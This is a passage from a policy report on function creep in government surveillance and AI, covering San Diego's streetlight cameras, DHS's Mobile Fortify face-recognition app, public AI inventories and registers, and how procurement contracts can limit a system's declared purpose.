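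From the start, San Diego bought more than its traffic and energy purposes required (gap 1). The city did not need to keep video that people could watch in order to count cars. Portland, Oregon, used the same technology for planning and stored none, and Elliott advised that San Diego could do the same by setting the storage time to zero. But the ordinance also included "public safety", which covers almost any police use. The detectives' requests were therefore a new use (gap 3) under the staff summary but not under the ordinance.

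When a city had not recorded a purpose, officials could also describe one afterward. The City of San Diego (2019) told residents in a presentation that staff had placed the lights "strategically" to benefit data collection and public safety. In January 2020 Elliott wrote that staff had chosen the locations solely for planning, and she counted helping first responders as planning.

### The benefits, and the ordinance that followed

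The police make a strong case for the cameras. Before the shutdown, detectives obtained footage 322 times and called it critical or helpful in 185 of those instances, according to the San Diego Police Department. In one murder case, the cameras followed a masked robber for ten blocks until he took off the mask. After a collision killed a driver's wife, footage cleared the driver, whom the other motorist had blamed. These are real benefits, but the figures come from the detectives and don't show how many cases they would have solved without the footage.

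The energy savings also held up. Crawford (2020), in *San Diego*, reported savings of about $70,000 a month from 4,792 refitted lights, or roughly $175 per light per year, against the $171 implied by the city's forecast. Voice of San Diego found that the traffic data had not been very useful, although it was one of the project's main selling points. In a 2020 memo, a city manager complained of cost overruns and lax supervision. Apart from the electricity savings, the best-documented benefit came from a use that staff had not presented to the council.

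In January 2020 the San Diego council's Public Safety Committee rejected rules that covered only the streetlights and began work on an ordinance covering all the city's surveillance technology. The ordinance's backers also wanted a privacy commission with no politicians or police officers on it. The city adopted the ordinance in 2022, and the police used the new process to ask for their cameras back. In August 2023, despite objections from many of the original critics, the council let them put cameras and license-plate readers on 500 streetlights (Axios, *San Diego approves smart streetlight cameras*, 2023).

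The new system can do more than the old one, including read license plates, which the police had ruled out for streetlights in 2019 to protect privacy. But the council approved the expansion openly, so it is not function creep in Koops's sense. The San Diego Police Department's *Surveillance Impact Report Smart Streetlights* (2024) describes round-the-clock video and plate reading for police use and excludes face recognition and gunshot detection, so anyone can now compare the system with that description.

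Ordinances of this kind cover only technology that counts as surveillance. A police department that wants cameras must explain them to the council, but a city office that adopts a free chatbot to help decide who gets a service may not have to explain it to anyone.

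## What did government records show about the Mobile Fortify face-recognition app?

City ordinances like San Diego's do not bind federal agencies. At the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the first check on a new surveillance tool is a form called a privacy threshold analysis. Staff describe the tool on the form, and privacy officers decide whether the department must give the public a privacy impact assessment, a longer document that explains what the tool collects and why.

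In 2025 DHS gave immigration agents Mobile Fortify, a phone app that identifies people by their faces, without publishing an assessment of it. Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which polices the borders, developed the app. CBP agents use it, as do officers of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people inside the country. The public learned of the app from leaked emails five weeks after it went into service.

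### How a scan works

The steps below combine the privacy form, as described in Biometric Update's *ICE’s use of CBP biometric surveillance app built on paper thin oversight*, with ICE's user manuals, as described in 404 Media's *Inside ICE’s Supercharged Facial Recognition App of 200 Million Images*.

1. An agent points a phone at someone and photographs the face.
2. The app sends the photo to CBP's face-matching system, which searches a bank of government images. In July 2025 it held about 200 million.
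3. If the search finds no match, the agent can photograph the person's fingertips, and the app looks for the prints in DHS's main biometric database.
4. The phone shows what the government holds on a match, such as name, date of birth, nationality, family relationships, a possible visa overstay and any deportation order.
5. CBP stores the photo or prints, tagged with the location, for 15 years, even if nothing matched.

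The information comes from CBP, the State Department, the FBI and state records, and the manuals allow for ICE to add commercial databases later.

### From the border to the street

Congress told DHS to build a biometric record of people entering and leaving the country, and CBP developed its matching system, the Traveler Verification Service, for that purpose. The service compares a traveler's face with photos from passports, visas and earlier border crossings. This history comes mainly from the State of Illinois and City of Chicago's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed against DHS. The complaint is an opponent's account, but for these points it relies largely on statutes and DHS's own documents.

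| | At the border | With Mobile Fortify |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whom agents scan | Arriving and departing travelers | Anyone they "encounter", and that person's associates |
| Can a US citizen decline? | Yes | No |
| How long CBP keeps a citizen's photo | Until it confirms the person's identity | 15 years |
| Published privacy assessment | One for each new phase, ending with 49 pages in 2018 | None of its own |

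DHS also used to have a general rule on face recognition, Directive 026-11, issued in September 2023. It required tests for bias and a review of every use, and it barred officers from taking enforcement action based on a match alone. According to Illinois and Chicago, DHS rescinded the directive by February 14, 2025. But in November 2025 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025) and 24 other groups wrote to DHS's chief privacy officer to ask whether it still applied.

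Illinois and Chicago date the app's privacy form to February 2025, while EPIC dates it to May 12. DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory*, the department's public list of its AI systems, lists the app as operational from May 20, so by either date officials completed the form before the app went into operation.

The inventory entry also shows that ICE does not contract directly with NEC, the Japanese company that supplies the matching software, but gets the software through an arrangement between NEC and CBP. DHS had not officially confirmed NEC's role before it published the entry in January 2026, according to Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC*. A search of ICE's contracts would therefore not have turned up the NEC face-matching software that ICE officers were using on the street.

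### Old paperwork for a new use

The privacy officers at CBP and ICE wrote on the form that the app was "privacy sensitive" and required an impact assessment and a public notice about the records it creates. They then decided that "existing privacy documentation is sufficient", and the department published nothing new.

ICE pointed to a 2019 assessment of its enforcement database. According to EPIC, that assessment deals with taking biometrics from people under investigation or subject to removal, whom ICE already knows about. But a leaked ICE email quoted by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, which catalogs changes in US immigration policy, told staff to use Mobile Fortify "to identify people whose identity ICE officers do not know".

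Scanning strangers is a new activity, and it was the part that most needed an assessment. Relying on the 2019 paper could have been reasonable if officers had only replaced a desktop fingerprint scanner with a phone to check people already in custody, because the paper would have covered most of that change.

404 Media obtained the form through a freedom-of-information request and published its findings around the end of October 2025 in *You Can't Refuse To Be Scanned by ICE's Facial Recognition App*. By then agents had been using the app for five months. Officials wrote on the form that ICE gives people no opportunity to decline, and that agents may collect information "regardless of citizenship or immigration status".

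### Does a match prove who someone is?

404 Media's *ICE Is Using a New Facial Recognition App to Identify People* quotes one of the leaked emails, which promised ICE staff "real-time biometric identity verification". In biometrics, verification usually means comparing a face with one claimed identity, as when an officer checks a traveler against a passport. An agent who does not know who someone is needs identification, a harder task that involves searching many faces for the most likely match.

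If the software wrongly matched photos of two different people once in every 100 million comparisons, a search of 200 million images would return about two wrong candidates, on average, for a person who was not in the database. A stricter threshold would reduce these errors, but the software would then miss more people who are in the database.

DHS worded its inventory carefully, describing the matching systems as returning "possible matches". CBP does not treat a face match as conclusive at the border. EPIC cites a federal rule from October 2025 under which officers check other sources, such as identity documents, when there is a problem with a match.

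In 404 Media's *ICE and CBP Agents Are Scanning Peoples’ Faces on the Street*, a critic of the app said ICE officials had told outsiders that an apparent match was a "definitive" determination of a person's status. By this account, an officer could disregard a birth certificate if the app identified its holder as a foreigner. The account is secondhand, and the privacy form, as published accounts describe it, contains no claim that strong.

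There is also direct evidence that the app makes mistakes. According to 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice*, a CBP official testified that agents scanned a detained woman during an immigration raid and got two different names, both wrong. One case isn't enough to establish how often this happens. EPIC also describes a citizen whom ICE wrongly judged deportable after a "biometric confirmation", but its source dates from April 2025, before the app went into service.

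DHS might have had better evidence if it had finished testing the app. It classed the app as "high-impact", a label for AI that can significantly affect people's rights or safety. Eight months after launch, its inventory still listed pre-deployment testing, the impact assessment and a way for people to appeal as "in-progress". FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that DHS generally filled in such missing information for its high-impact systems in July 2026, but the article does not discuss Mobile Fortify.

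### The department's defense

On the privacy form, officials cited the Immigration and Nationality Act and a 1996 immigration law as their authority for the app, and linked it to President Trump's January 20, 2025 executive order on immigration enforcement. Biometric Update objects that the statutes are older than mobile face recognition, but this objection is weak on its own because officials routinely apply old statutes to new tools. Illinois and Chicago make a stronger argument that Congress has already named the people DHS may collect biometrics from, including visa applicants, travelers at entry and exit points, and immigrants in removal proceedings. Those categories don't cover a teenager on a bicycle in Illinois. If the general power to enforce immigration law also covers biometrics, the narrower provisions would seem to have little purpose.

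CBP stores every photo taken with Mobile Fortify, and agents can later retrieve it by name or by face. DHS maintains that the app does not create a new system of records requiring its own notice, because the phone keeps no records and the app only gives agents a new way into systems the department had already documented.

The practical case for the app is stronger. In the inventory, officials described agents working in the field with limited information and several separate databases, and they listed protecting victims among the app's uses. A correct match could also spare a citizen a trip to a detention center. Illinois and Chicago describe such a case in their complaint. It says agents stopped Jesus Gutierrez, a citizen walking home from the gym without identification, handcuffed him, and put him in an unmarked car. They then used the scan to confirm that he was a citizen, as he had already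 told them.

DHS did not make this case publicly in 2025. When 404 Media asked about the app in October, the department said it would not "confirm or deny law enforcement capabilities or methods", although CBP confirmed its agents were using it.

### The lawsuit by Illinois and Chicago

Illinois and Chicago sued on January 12, 2026, over Operation Midway Blitz, an immigration enforcement campaign that began in the Chicago area in September 2025. Their complaints included the app, street questioning, tear gas and arrests without warrants. Illinois and Chicago asked the court to end the scanning, arguing that it exceeded DHS's legal authority.

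Illinois and Chicago allege that DHS had used Mobile Fortify in the field over 100,000 times. They give no source for the figure, and DHS has not had to answer it in court. If the figure is right, agents averaged over 400 scans a day between launch and the lawsuit. It would still not show how many people they scanned, how many matches were correct or how many scans led to an arrest.

The government moved to dismiss *State of Illinois v. Department of Homeland Security* in March, and Judge Sara Ellis heard arguments in September, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket. Ellis dismissed the case on November 30. She found that the state and city lacked standing, the right to bring the case, because many agents had left Illinois before the state and city sued, which made any future harm speculative (Chicago Sun-Times, quoted in Miller, *Isabel’s afternoon roundup*, 2026).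 Focal News' *Federal Judge Dismisses Illinois and Chicago Lawsuit Over Operation Midway Blitz* (2026) adds that an earlier appeals court decision had cast doubt on whether they could get an order against the campaign at all.

Ellis wrote that she "does not condone" the administration's conduct, but she did not decide whether the scans were lawful. The plaintiffs may file again by February 1, 2027, and Ellis advised them to focus on policies that agents are actively enforcing at the time. For Mobile Fortify, they would need evidence of current scans in Illinois. The best evidence would be the app's usage records, which DHS holds.

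### Versions for local police

DHS has also extended face scanning to local police who do immigration work under 287(g) agreements. In November 2025, 404 Media reported that CBP had launched an app for them called Mobile Identify. After a scan, the app tells the officer either to contact ICE about detaining the person or to let them go, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. Withholding the person's file gives them some privacy, but an officer who sees only an instruction has less reason to doubt it than an agent who sees a name and date of birth that don't fit.

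A second app, the ICE Task Force Module, came to light in June 2026, when *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) described its internal DHS privacy form. ICE planned to offer the app to potentially more than 1,000 local agencies. Raw Story's *Unearthed docs show ICE plans to arm police with 'flawed' facial recognition* (2026) puts the number at over 1,200 departments in 32 states and reports a database of 250 million images. That is 50 million more than the Mobile Fortify manuals gave a year earlier, though the two figures may not count the same things.

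Accounts differ on how far the rollout had progressed. Cox called it a plan, but according to the Tracking Project, the form gives a launch date of September 24, 2025. Two weeks after Cox's article, *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (Anderson, 2026) reported that some officers already had it. ICE may have started with a few departments and planned to add the rest. It is also unclear how many apps there are, since Biometric Update thought the Task Force Module was probably Mobile Fortify under another name.

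Nate Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union told Cox that the form was "embarrassingly cursory" and that police would make immigration decisions without the necessary training. The Tracking Project notes that it was unclear how police would learn to use the app, whether anyone could audit its data and how a person could challenge a wrong match.

### Which kinds of gap?

| Discrepancy | Kind of gap | Record that exposed it | Time after launch |
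| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agents use a border matching system on the street | Changed in use (gap 3) | Leaked ICE emails, June 2025 | 5 weeks |
| An app for finding deportable immigrants keeps citizens' photos for 15 years | Wide from the start (gap 1) | Privacy form, released on request, about the end of October 2025 | 5 months |
| ICE reportedly calls a match "definitive", but the system returns "possible matches" | Short of the announcement (gap 4) | DHS inventory, January 2026 | 8 months |
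| Local police scan faces for ICE | Changed in use (gap 3) | Privacy form for the Task Force Module, June 2026 | 8 months after that app's launch |

In the second row, only the retention of citizens' photos was clearly wider than the app's stated purpose required. Officials wrote on the form that the app was meant to identify immigrants who are "removable from the United States". Agents often cannot know whether someone is a citizen until they have the result, so a ban on scanning citizens would have defeated that purpose. The app could still have served it if citizens' photos were deleted after the match, as CBP already does at the border.

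The third row depends on the "definitive" remark, which was reported secondhand. If ICE officials never made it, the evidence shows that the tool can make mistakes, but not that officials misdescribed it.

The move from border to street might also count as a change during the contract (gap 2), because it required a new app. CBP's agreement with NEC would help settle this by showing whether the company had agreed to supply matching for use away from the border.

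On either reading, the move fits Koops's definition of function creep better than Maven or San Diego's streetlights do. Critics recognized a change in kind as soon as the emails leaked, but DHS's privacy officers, who were responsible for identifying such changes, treated the move as covered by a 2019 assessment of something else.

Scanning protesters would be a further change in how the app is used. EPIC points to videos of ICE agents aiming phones at demonstrators, but officers also film protests with ordinary cameras, so only the app's logs could show whether the agents were running searches.

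## Do public inventories and registers say what government AI is used for?

Several governments now publish lists of the AI systems they use, so in principle the public can learn about a tool like Mobile Fortify without a leak. These lists need to be both correct and complete. A list is correct if it describes its systems accurately, and complete if it includes every system that belongs on it. For example, a city that accurately lists its traffic cameras but omits the free chatbot in its benefits office has a correct but incomplete list.

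### How nuclear inspectors test a declaration

Both terms are standard in nuclear safeguards, the inspections that check whether countries are diverting nuclear material to weapons. Governments declare their material to the International Atomic Energy Agency, and its inspectors measure the material and compare the results with the accounts. For decades the agency focused on this test of correctness. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret enrichment program, partly at a site they had been visiting regularly.

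The agency has since put much more work into completeness. Under the Additional Protocol, a model agreement from 1997, inspectors can visit more places at short notice. They also swab surfaces for particles left by enrichment and check satellite images for undeclared buildings.

Checking the entries on a list cannot reveal what is missing from it, and this is as true of AI registers as of nuclear inventories. But most nuclear inspection methods don't work for AI. An office that starts ranking benefit claimants with a chatbot leaves no particles to detect, and copying a model does not reduce the original stock. Purpose is even harder to check. Inspectors can weigh uranium without knowing what its owner intends, but the purpose of a general model depends on what somebody types into it. AI registers also have no inspectors with a treaty right to enter buildings. The closest equivalent in the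 United States is the Government Accountability Office (GAO), whose auditors can read internal lists and question officials, though they usually do so when Congress asks and for a few agencies at a time.

### What US agencies have to declare

A 2020 executive order, later made law, requires federal agencies to list their AI uses every year. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the rules. Its April 2025 memo on AI use, M-25-21, kept this requirement, and OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) contains the reporting form. Agencies describe the problem the AI is meant to solve, its expected benefits and its outputs. They also give its stage of development, the vendor's name and the data used to train or test it.

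The form has further questions about "high-impact" uses, such as Mobile Fortify. A use gets this label if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Once such a use is fully deployed, the agency must report on testing, impact assessment, monitoring, operator training and appeals.

| Kind of use | What the agency sends to OMB | What the public gets |
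| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary use | A full entry | The same entry |
| Use the agency may lawfully keep secret | A full entry | Part of the entry, or nothing |
| One of 20 common office uses, such as drafting text or writing code | A certification that the use exists | The name of the category |
| Basic or applied research | Usually nothing | Usually nothing |
| Part of a national security system | Nothing | Nothing |
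| Any use by the Defense Department or an intelligence agency | Nothing | Nothing |

Project Maven and the Pentagon's agreements with AI companies fall in the last row, so the inventory doesn't cover them. The office category matters for general-purpose chatbots. OMB reasonably argues that agencies can't write an entry for every employee who drafts a memo with AI, and it still requires a separate entry for any high-impact use. But the agency decides which uses are high-impact, and it may never add an entry for an employee who gradually moves from drafting letters to drafting decisions.

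OMB requires agencies to release whatever parts of an entry they can, and bars them from withholding an entry to hide a violation of law or avoid embarrassment. The Justice Department (DOJ) says on its inventory page that it applied freedom-of-information standards to sensitive law enforcement uses and preferred partial release to full withholding. FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement* reports that the department's 2025 inventory has 315 entries, 188 of them active. It also reports that the department acknowledged withholding some information, though readers cannot judge whether it withheld the right things.

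### What auditors found

In its first government-wide review, GAO found that only 5 of 20 agencies had given comprehensive information about every use they listed. The other 15 had gaps or errors, and two had listed things they later decided were not AI. According to Federal News Network, agencies reported 888 public uses to the auditors and 353 that were sensitive or otherwise undisclosed, so more than a quarter of the reported uses were not public.

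GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), on cybersecurity at DHS, found that the department did not verify whether the entries in its AI inventory were correctly characterized. Of the two cybersecurity uses GAO checked, one was not AI.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an audit of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, is the most thorough test of a single list. The IRS had 126 active uses on its internal list in June 2025. It could have published 61 of them, while the other 65 were sensitive or were exempt research. GAO found at least one quality problem in 62 entries. More than a quarter of the 126 entries gave no expected benefit, and nearly a tenth omitted basic facts about the status of the use.

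Most of these faults are blanks, which readers can see, but one entry had a more serious problem. The IRS developed an AI tool to help select tax returns for research audits. Two other units later began using it to choose taxpayers for audit because they looked likely to be breaking the rules. All three uses were listed under one entry. GAO argued that each context has its own risks and might need its own high-impact decision, while IRS officials replied that all three uses had a similar goal. A broadly declared purpose can hide function creep. If officials define the purpose as "selecting returns for audit", it has not changed, even though a taxpayer flagged as a suspect is in a different position from one in a research sample.

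An inventory entry can record that a tool's use has expanded beyond its original purpose. DHS's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2025), now archived, included SenTop, a text-analysis package. Staff first built it to study survey answers about purchasing and, according to the entry, later extended it to other kinds of text.

GAO also found tools the IRS had left off its list. One was the AI that ID.me, a contractor, used to verify taxpayers' identities, including with biometrics. IRS officials had not known the service used AI. The agency's criminal investigators had several contracted tools for gathering online information to build cases, and none was on the list. Some officials thought the rules didn't cover contracted AI, and investigators also worried about revealing their methods to colleagues outside law enforcement.

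The rest will be hard to find. As of May 2025, procurement staff had not searched the IRS's existing contracts for AI. They told GAO that keyword searches might miss some AI contracts, because contracts describe the results the agency wants rather than the technology. The move toward performance-based requirements in federal purchasing could make AI even harder to find.

Late entries are common too. The IRS began work on a system for spotting insider threats in November 2022 but did not list it until June 2025. Biometric Update's *DHS struggles to implement AI strategy amid federal policy shifts* reports the inspector general's finding that DHS documented 13 uses at least a year late. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), on small business contracting, found that the Small Business Administration published its first inventory in March 2026, although it had a number of AI uses before 2025.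 Agency officials could not work out why nobody had published one earlier.

An agency may also lack the staff to meet both tests. After losing staff in 2025, the IRS team that runs the inventory suspended its quality reviews and accepted entries with little more than a name, a contact and a business unit. Officials said they preferred a partial entry to none. That is probably the right choice for a small team, because an auditor can follow up on a thin entry but would find a missing one only by chance.

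These problems make the totals a poor measure of how much AI the government uses. Agencies reported about 3,600 uses for 2025, nearly 70% more than the year before, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. NASA's count rose from 18 to 425, but its spokeswoman said this was mainly because of a change in reporting, with no major change in use.

### Did Homeland Security leave 60 uses off its public list?

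Three advocacy groups (Mijente, Just Futures Law and Surveillance Resistance Lab) allege that DHS had identified 238 AI uses by 2025 while more than 60 others remained on an undisclosed internal inventory, according to Biometric Update's *ICE biometrics underpin broader surveillance network, report argues*.

The first number is right. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) also counted 238 entries in the January 2026 release, but wrongly described them all as deployed. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) gives figures for active uses that total 205. The other 33 are presumably retired, since OMB requires agencies to list a discontinued use for one more year.

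The second number is much less reliable. It may come from the DHS inspector general, who according to Nextgov reported in February 2025 that the department had initially left 66 uses out of its mandatory reporting, including a face-recognition system at ICE. If so, the groups listed an older finding next to a newer total, and some of the 66 may now be among the 238. Adding the two figures to conclude that DHS has about 300 uses would be unsafe.

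DHS very likely has some unpublished uses, since OMB allows them and they made up more than half the list at the IRS. The inspector general found a failure to report at all, which is more troubling than an unpublished entry that OMB has seen. The same audit concluded that DHS had no formal process to identify, review and validate the data in its AI reports, according to Biometric Update's *DHS’s compliance with AI privacy, civil liberties requirements lacking, IG says*.

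In some respects DHS has become more open. Its December 2024 inventory listed 158 active uses of AI, and it had published 67 uses a year earlier, according to FedScoop's *Department of Homeland Security reveals nearly 160 ways it’s using AI*. DHS attributed the longer list partly to its governing board's decision to reveal as much as possible.

About 77% of the risk-management fields in the new DHS inventory could be blank even if DHS had followed every rule, because OMB requires most of those fields only for deployed high-impact uses, and DHS classed 55 of the 238 entries as high-impact. This weakens another criticism, from *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts*, in which Hendrix (2026) calculated that more than 80% of the fields were empty.

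### A true entry that tells the reader little

ICE officers use a Palantir tool called ELITE (Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting for Enforcement). DHS's inventory entry, *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, describes the problem as "unstructured, hard‑to‑read address information in records like rap sheets and warrants". The AI extracts the addresses so officers can "build usable enforcement leads".

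An official's testimony and internal ICE material give more detail. 404 Media's *ELITE* reports that the tool maps potential deportation targets, provides a dossier on each person and scores how likely their address is to be current. ICE uses it to find places where many people it might detain could be living. 404 Media's *Here is the User Guide for ELITE* adds that the address scores use data from the Department of Health and Human Services and other agencies.

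This does not show that anything in the entry is false. The generative AI may do only what DHS described, turning messy documents into clean addresses, while ordinary software draws the map. An inventory of AI uses covers the AI component, so DHS could describe that component truthfully and still leave readers thinking the tool is a clerical aid. Only the phrase "enforcement leads" hints at what the addresses are for, and few people would guess from it that officers use the tool to choose neighborhoods to raid.

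The narrow description also freed ICE from extra safeguards, such as testing and an appeal process. DHS presumed that ELITE was high-impact, then determined that it wasn't, because its outputs "are limited to normalized address data" and are not a principal basis for significant decisions. That reasoning is consistent with OMB's wording, since an officer has other information and chooses where to go, but it doesn't serve the rule's aim well, because a wrong address can send armed officers to the wrong home.

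DHS gave 49 entries the same classification, out of about 110 across the government. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it can be very hard to tell whether an output is the principal basis for a decision. She thought it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. Under that test, ELITE would almost certainly count.

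### The British and Dutch registers

The UK publishes its entries under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which became mandatory for central government departments in 2024. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found only 33 published records as of January 2025, and departments have added more since. No one has a reliable count of the systems in use to compare with that number. The closest figure comes from a National Audit Office survey in autumn 2023, in which 32 of 87 government bodies reported having deployed AI. Only 8 of the 32 said they always or usually complied with the standard. The 33 records and 32 bodies are not directly comparable, because some bodies have several systems and some of the records came from outside central government.

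Besides describing what a tool is for, officials filling in the British form are asked to describe what it is not designed for, in a field that the American form lacks.

In 2024, the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 central government organizations about their AI and learned of 433 systems, including some still on trial. Only 5% of them, about 22, were in the public algorithm register. Registration was not yet a general legal duty, so most of the missing entries broke no law. The register has grown since then, but only a repeat of the survey could show whether it now covers a larger share of the systems in use.

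Both surveys rely on what the organizations themselves told the auditors, which is the weakness that the safeguards agency discovered in Iraq. The 433 systems are those that officials declared privately, including hundreds that they hadn't registered. The count leaves out any systems that they didn't know about or chose not to mention, so the true Dutch share could be below 5%.

### The EU's database

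Under the EU's AI Act, a company must register an AI system and its "intended purpose" in an EU database before selling it for one of the Act's listed high-risk uses, which include policing, migration, welfare and hiring. A public authority must then register that it is using the system. The intended purpose is the use that the provider, usually the company that developed the system, intends for it, including the context and conditions of use. The provider describes this in instructions, sales material and technical documents.

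The authority's entry contains little about purpose. Officials give their contact details, link to the provider's entry and summarize any assessments of the system's effects on fundamental rights and data protection. The main source on what a welfare office uses a system for is therefore the provider's description of its product. An authority that changes the purpose enough to make a system high-risk takes on the provider's duties, but officials first have to recognize and admit the change.

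Police, migration, asylum and border authorities register their systems in a non-public section that only the European Commission and certain national regulators can read. Those entries also omit the description of the data and operating logic, which a regulator would need to judge a system like ELITE. The Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. If police also use such a system, the Act covers that use, but the government concerned is the first to judge whether a system qualifies as exclusive.

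There is little to test so far on registration under the EU AI Act. The Act's ban on certain AI practices has applied since February 2025, but its high-risk rules, including registration, were originally due to apply on August 2, 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses. The 2024 text also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make systems already on the market comply.

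### What makes an entry checkable

An outsider can check an entry only if other evidence could contradict something in it. ELITE's stated purpose, to help officers build leads, is compatible with almost anything ICE might do with an address. Five details would make such an entry much easier to check.

| Detail | What an outsider could compare it with | In OMB's 2025 form? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contract number | The statement of work and its modifications | No, only the vendor's name |
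| Data sources in daily use | Data-sharing agreements, privacy notices | No, only training and testing data |
| Users | Account lists, reports from the field | Only the agency and bureau |
| Prohibited uses | Audit logs, witnesses' accounts | No |
| Version date | Earlier versions of the entry | No, only the date operation began |

The contract number is the easiest detail to add, since it is already public for most unclassified purchases, and it would let a requester ask for the exact file. A vendor's name helps, as NEC's did in the Mobile Fortify entry, but a large vendor may hold dozens of contracts with one department.

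Police can fairly object to publishing every data source and user group, since that could help people evade an investigation. The objection is weaker for a list of prohibited uses. ICE could commit not to use ELITE on people with no immigration case, for instance, and this would not reveal how the tool works. Auditors could also check the tool's logs against that commitment.

Contractors often hold the evidence that inventories leave out. New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* found that DHS had developed only 5% of the uses in its 2024 inventory entirely in-house, and that only 16% of the contracted ones included information on how well the model performed.

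The date of an inventory matters because agencies revise their entries. FedScoop reported that when DHS revised its inventory in July 2026, it marked a translation tool for immigration interviews as deployed since June 2025, although the January version had listed the tool as in pre-deployment. ICE moved a license-plate reader from deployed back to pilot and deleted its safeguard fields, all of which had read "in-progress". CBP removed a traveler identity app's high-impact label and deleted its completed risk information without explanation. Readers can detect such changes only if someone saved the earlier file. Some agencies also fail to keep the permanent ID numbers that OMB requires, so a renamed entry can look like a new one.

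## Can a contract hold a system to its declared purpose?

Unlike an inventory entry, a contract is binding, so a city that wanted to keep its promise to use traffic cameras only for counting cars could write that limit into the purchase contract. But purchasing law exists mostly to make the seller perform, while a purpose limit restrains the buyer. If the cameras cannot count cars, the city can reject them or refuse to pay. If the vendor has delivered working cameras and been paid, and detectives then use them to look for demonstrators, the vendor may be the only party with a right under the contract to object.

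### Who can object when the buyer breaks the limit?

In US federal purchasing, a vendor that thinks an agency has exceeded its license can file a claim. It may win money or a ruling on what the contract means, but the courts that hear these claims generally cannot order the government to stop. A copyright suit can't stop the agency either, because federal law allows only damages, which would probably be small since the agency paid for the software. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys common goods and services for the whole government, has also long barred software licensors from suspending service on their own when they believe an agency is in breach.

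A vendor also has commercial reasons to stay quiet about a customer's conduct. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests the ruling against Anthropic could make contractors more careful about publicizing disputes with the Pentagon.

The people a system is used on have even less standing. American courts presume that members of the public benefit only incidentally from a government contract and so cannot sue to enforce it. In 2011 the Supreme Court used similar reasoning when it held that public clinics could not sue drug makers for breaking pricing agreements with the government, although the agreements existed to give the clinics lower prices.

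Rival companies can protest if an agency modifies a contract so heavily that it should have held a new competition. Adding plate readers to a traffic-counting contract might qualify. But a protest concerns what the agency buys, so rivals couldn't protest if detectives started using video the cameras already record, because that involves no new purchase.

### Uses that nobody foresaw

The economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued in 1986 that no contract can cover every situation, so what matters is who may decide in the situations it leaves out. They called this power the residual rights of control and equated it with ownership.

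A software license can leave the residual rights with either party.

- With an any-lawful-use clause, the buyer holds them, and only the law limits it.
- With named prohibitions, the buyer still decides about every use that the list leaves out.
- With a closed list of permitted uses, the buyer must come back to the seller for anything new.

Physical control can matter as much as the wording, as the Pentagon's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI showed.

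Giving the seller control does not necessarily stop a harmful use. Suppose police access to the city's cameras is worth $100,000 a year to the city, would cost the vendor $30,000 in lost customers, and would do residents harm that they value at $120,000. If the city holds the residual rights, the police start searching. If the vendor holds them, the city offers $65,000 for permission and the vendor accepts, because any price between $30,000 and $100,000 leaves both better off. The residents have no part in the bargain, so the searches go ahead either way, at a net loss of $50,000. The vendor would refuse only if the use cost it more than $100,000. In 2018, Google's employees raised the company's cost of working on Project Maven in roughly this way.

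Grossman and Hart were mainly interested in an earlier effect, that someone who expects to lose control later will invest less now. An agency that fears a supplier's veto won't build its operations around the supplier's model, and a supplier that fears unlimited use may not adapt its model for the agency. Under their theory, control should go to whichever party's investment matters more, so both sides of the argument over AI contracts can cite it.

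Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole objected in 1999 that parties who cannot describe future events may still be able to foresee what those events would be worth, and can agree on a procedure to handle them. Similarly, a city cannot list every future use of a camera, but it can require a council vote before any new use.

### What the American and European terms require

In April 2025, OMB issued a memo on buying AI alongside the memo that governs inventories. GSA's clause on large language models took effect on October 19, 2026. In Europe, procurement experts working with the European Commission published model contract clauses for AI and last updated them in March 2025. Public bodies can choose whether to use them.

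| | OMB memo, 2025 | GSA clause, 2026 | EU model clauses, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who describes the purpose? | The agency, in its requirements | The agency, in the contract or order | The public body, in an annex |
| Does it confine the buyer? | No | Probably, to the contract's purposes and scope | Hardly; the supplier's guarantees are tied to the intended purpose |
| What if the system changes? | The agency monitors performance | The vendor reports a material change for the worse within seven days | The supplier must correct a system that no longer complies |
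| Who tests or audits? | The agency, ideally before and after award | The government, with its own automated tests | The buyer may audit the supplier |

In the memo, OMB told agencies to communicate "clear and specific requirements", according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). OMB also strongly encouraged performance-based requirements, which do little to rule out other uses. More usefully, it told agencies to decide early whether a system will support a high-impact use and to tell bidders which transparency rules will then apply, which forces officials to think about purpose before they buy.

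GSA's first draft, from March 2026, favored the buyer most. *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) required the contractor to grant an irrevocable license "for any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing a request because of the vendor's "discretionary policies". GSA added that vendors would not have to retrain a model or alter its weights. A company could therefore have kept refusals it had trained into the model, but would have had to remove a separate filter that enforced its usage policy. The law firm Baker Botts read the draft as overriding vendors' safety policies. An agency and a vendor could still agree to narrow the license in a particular order.

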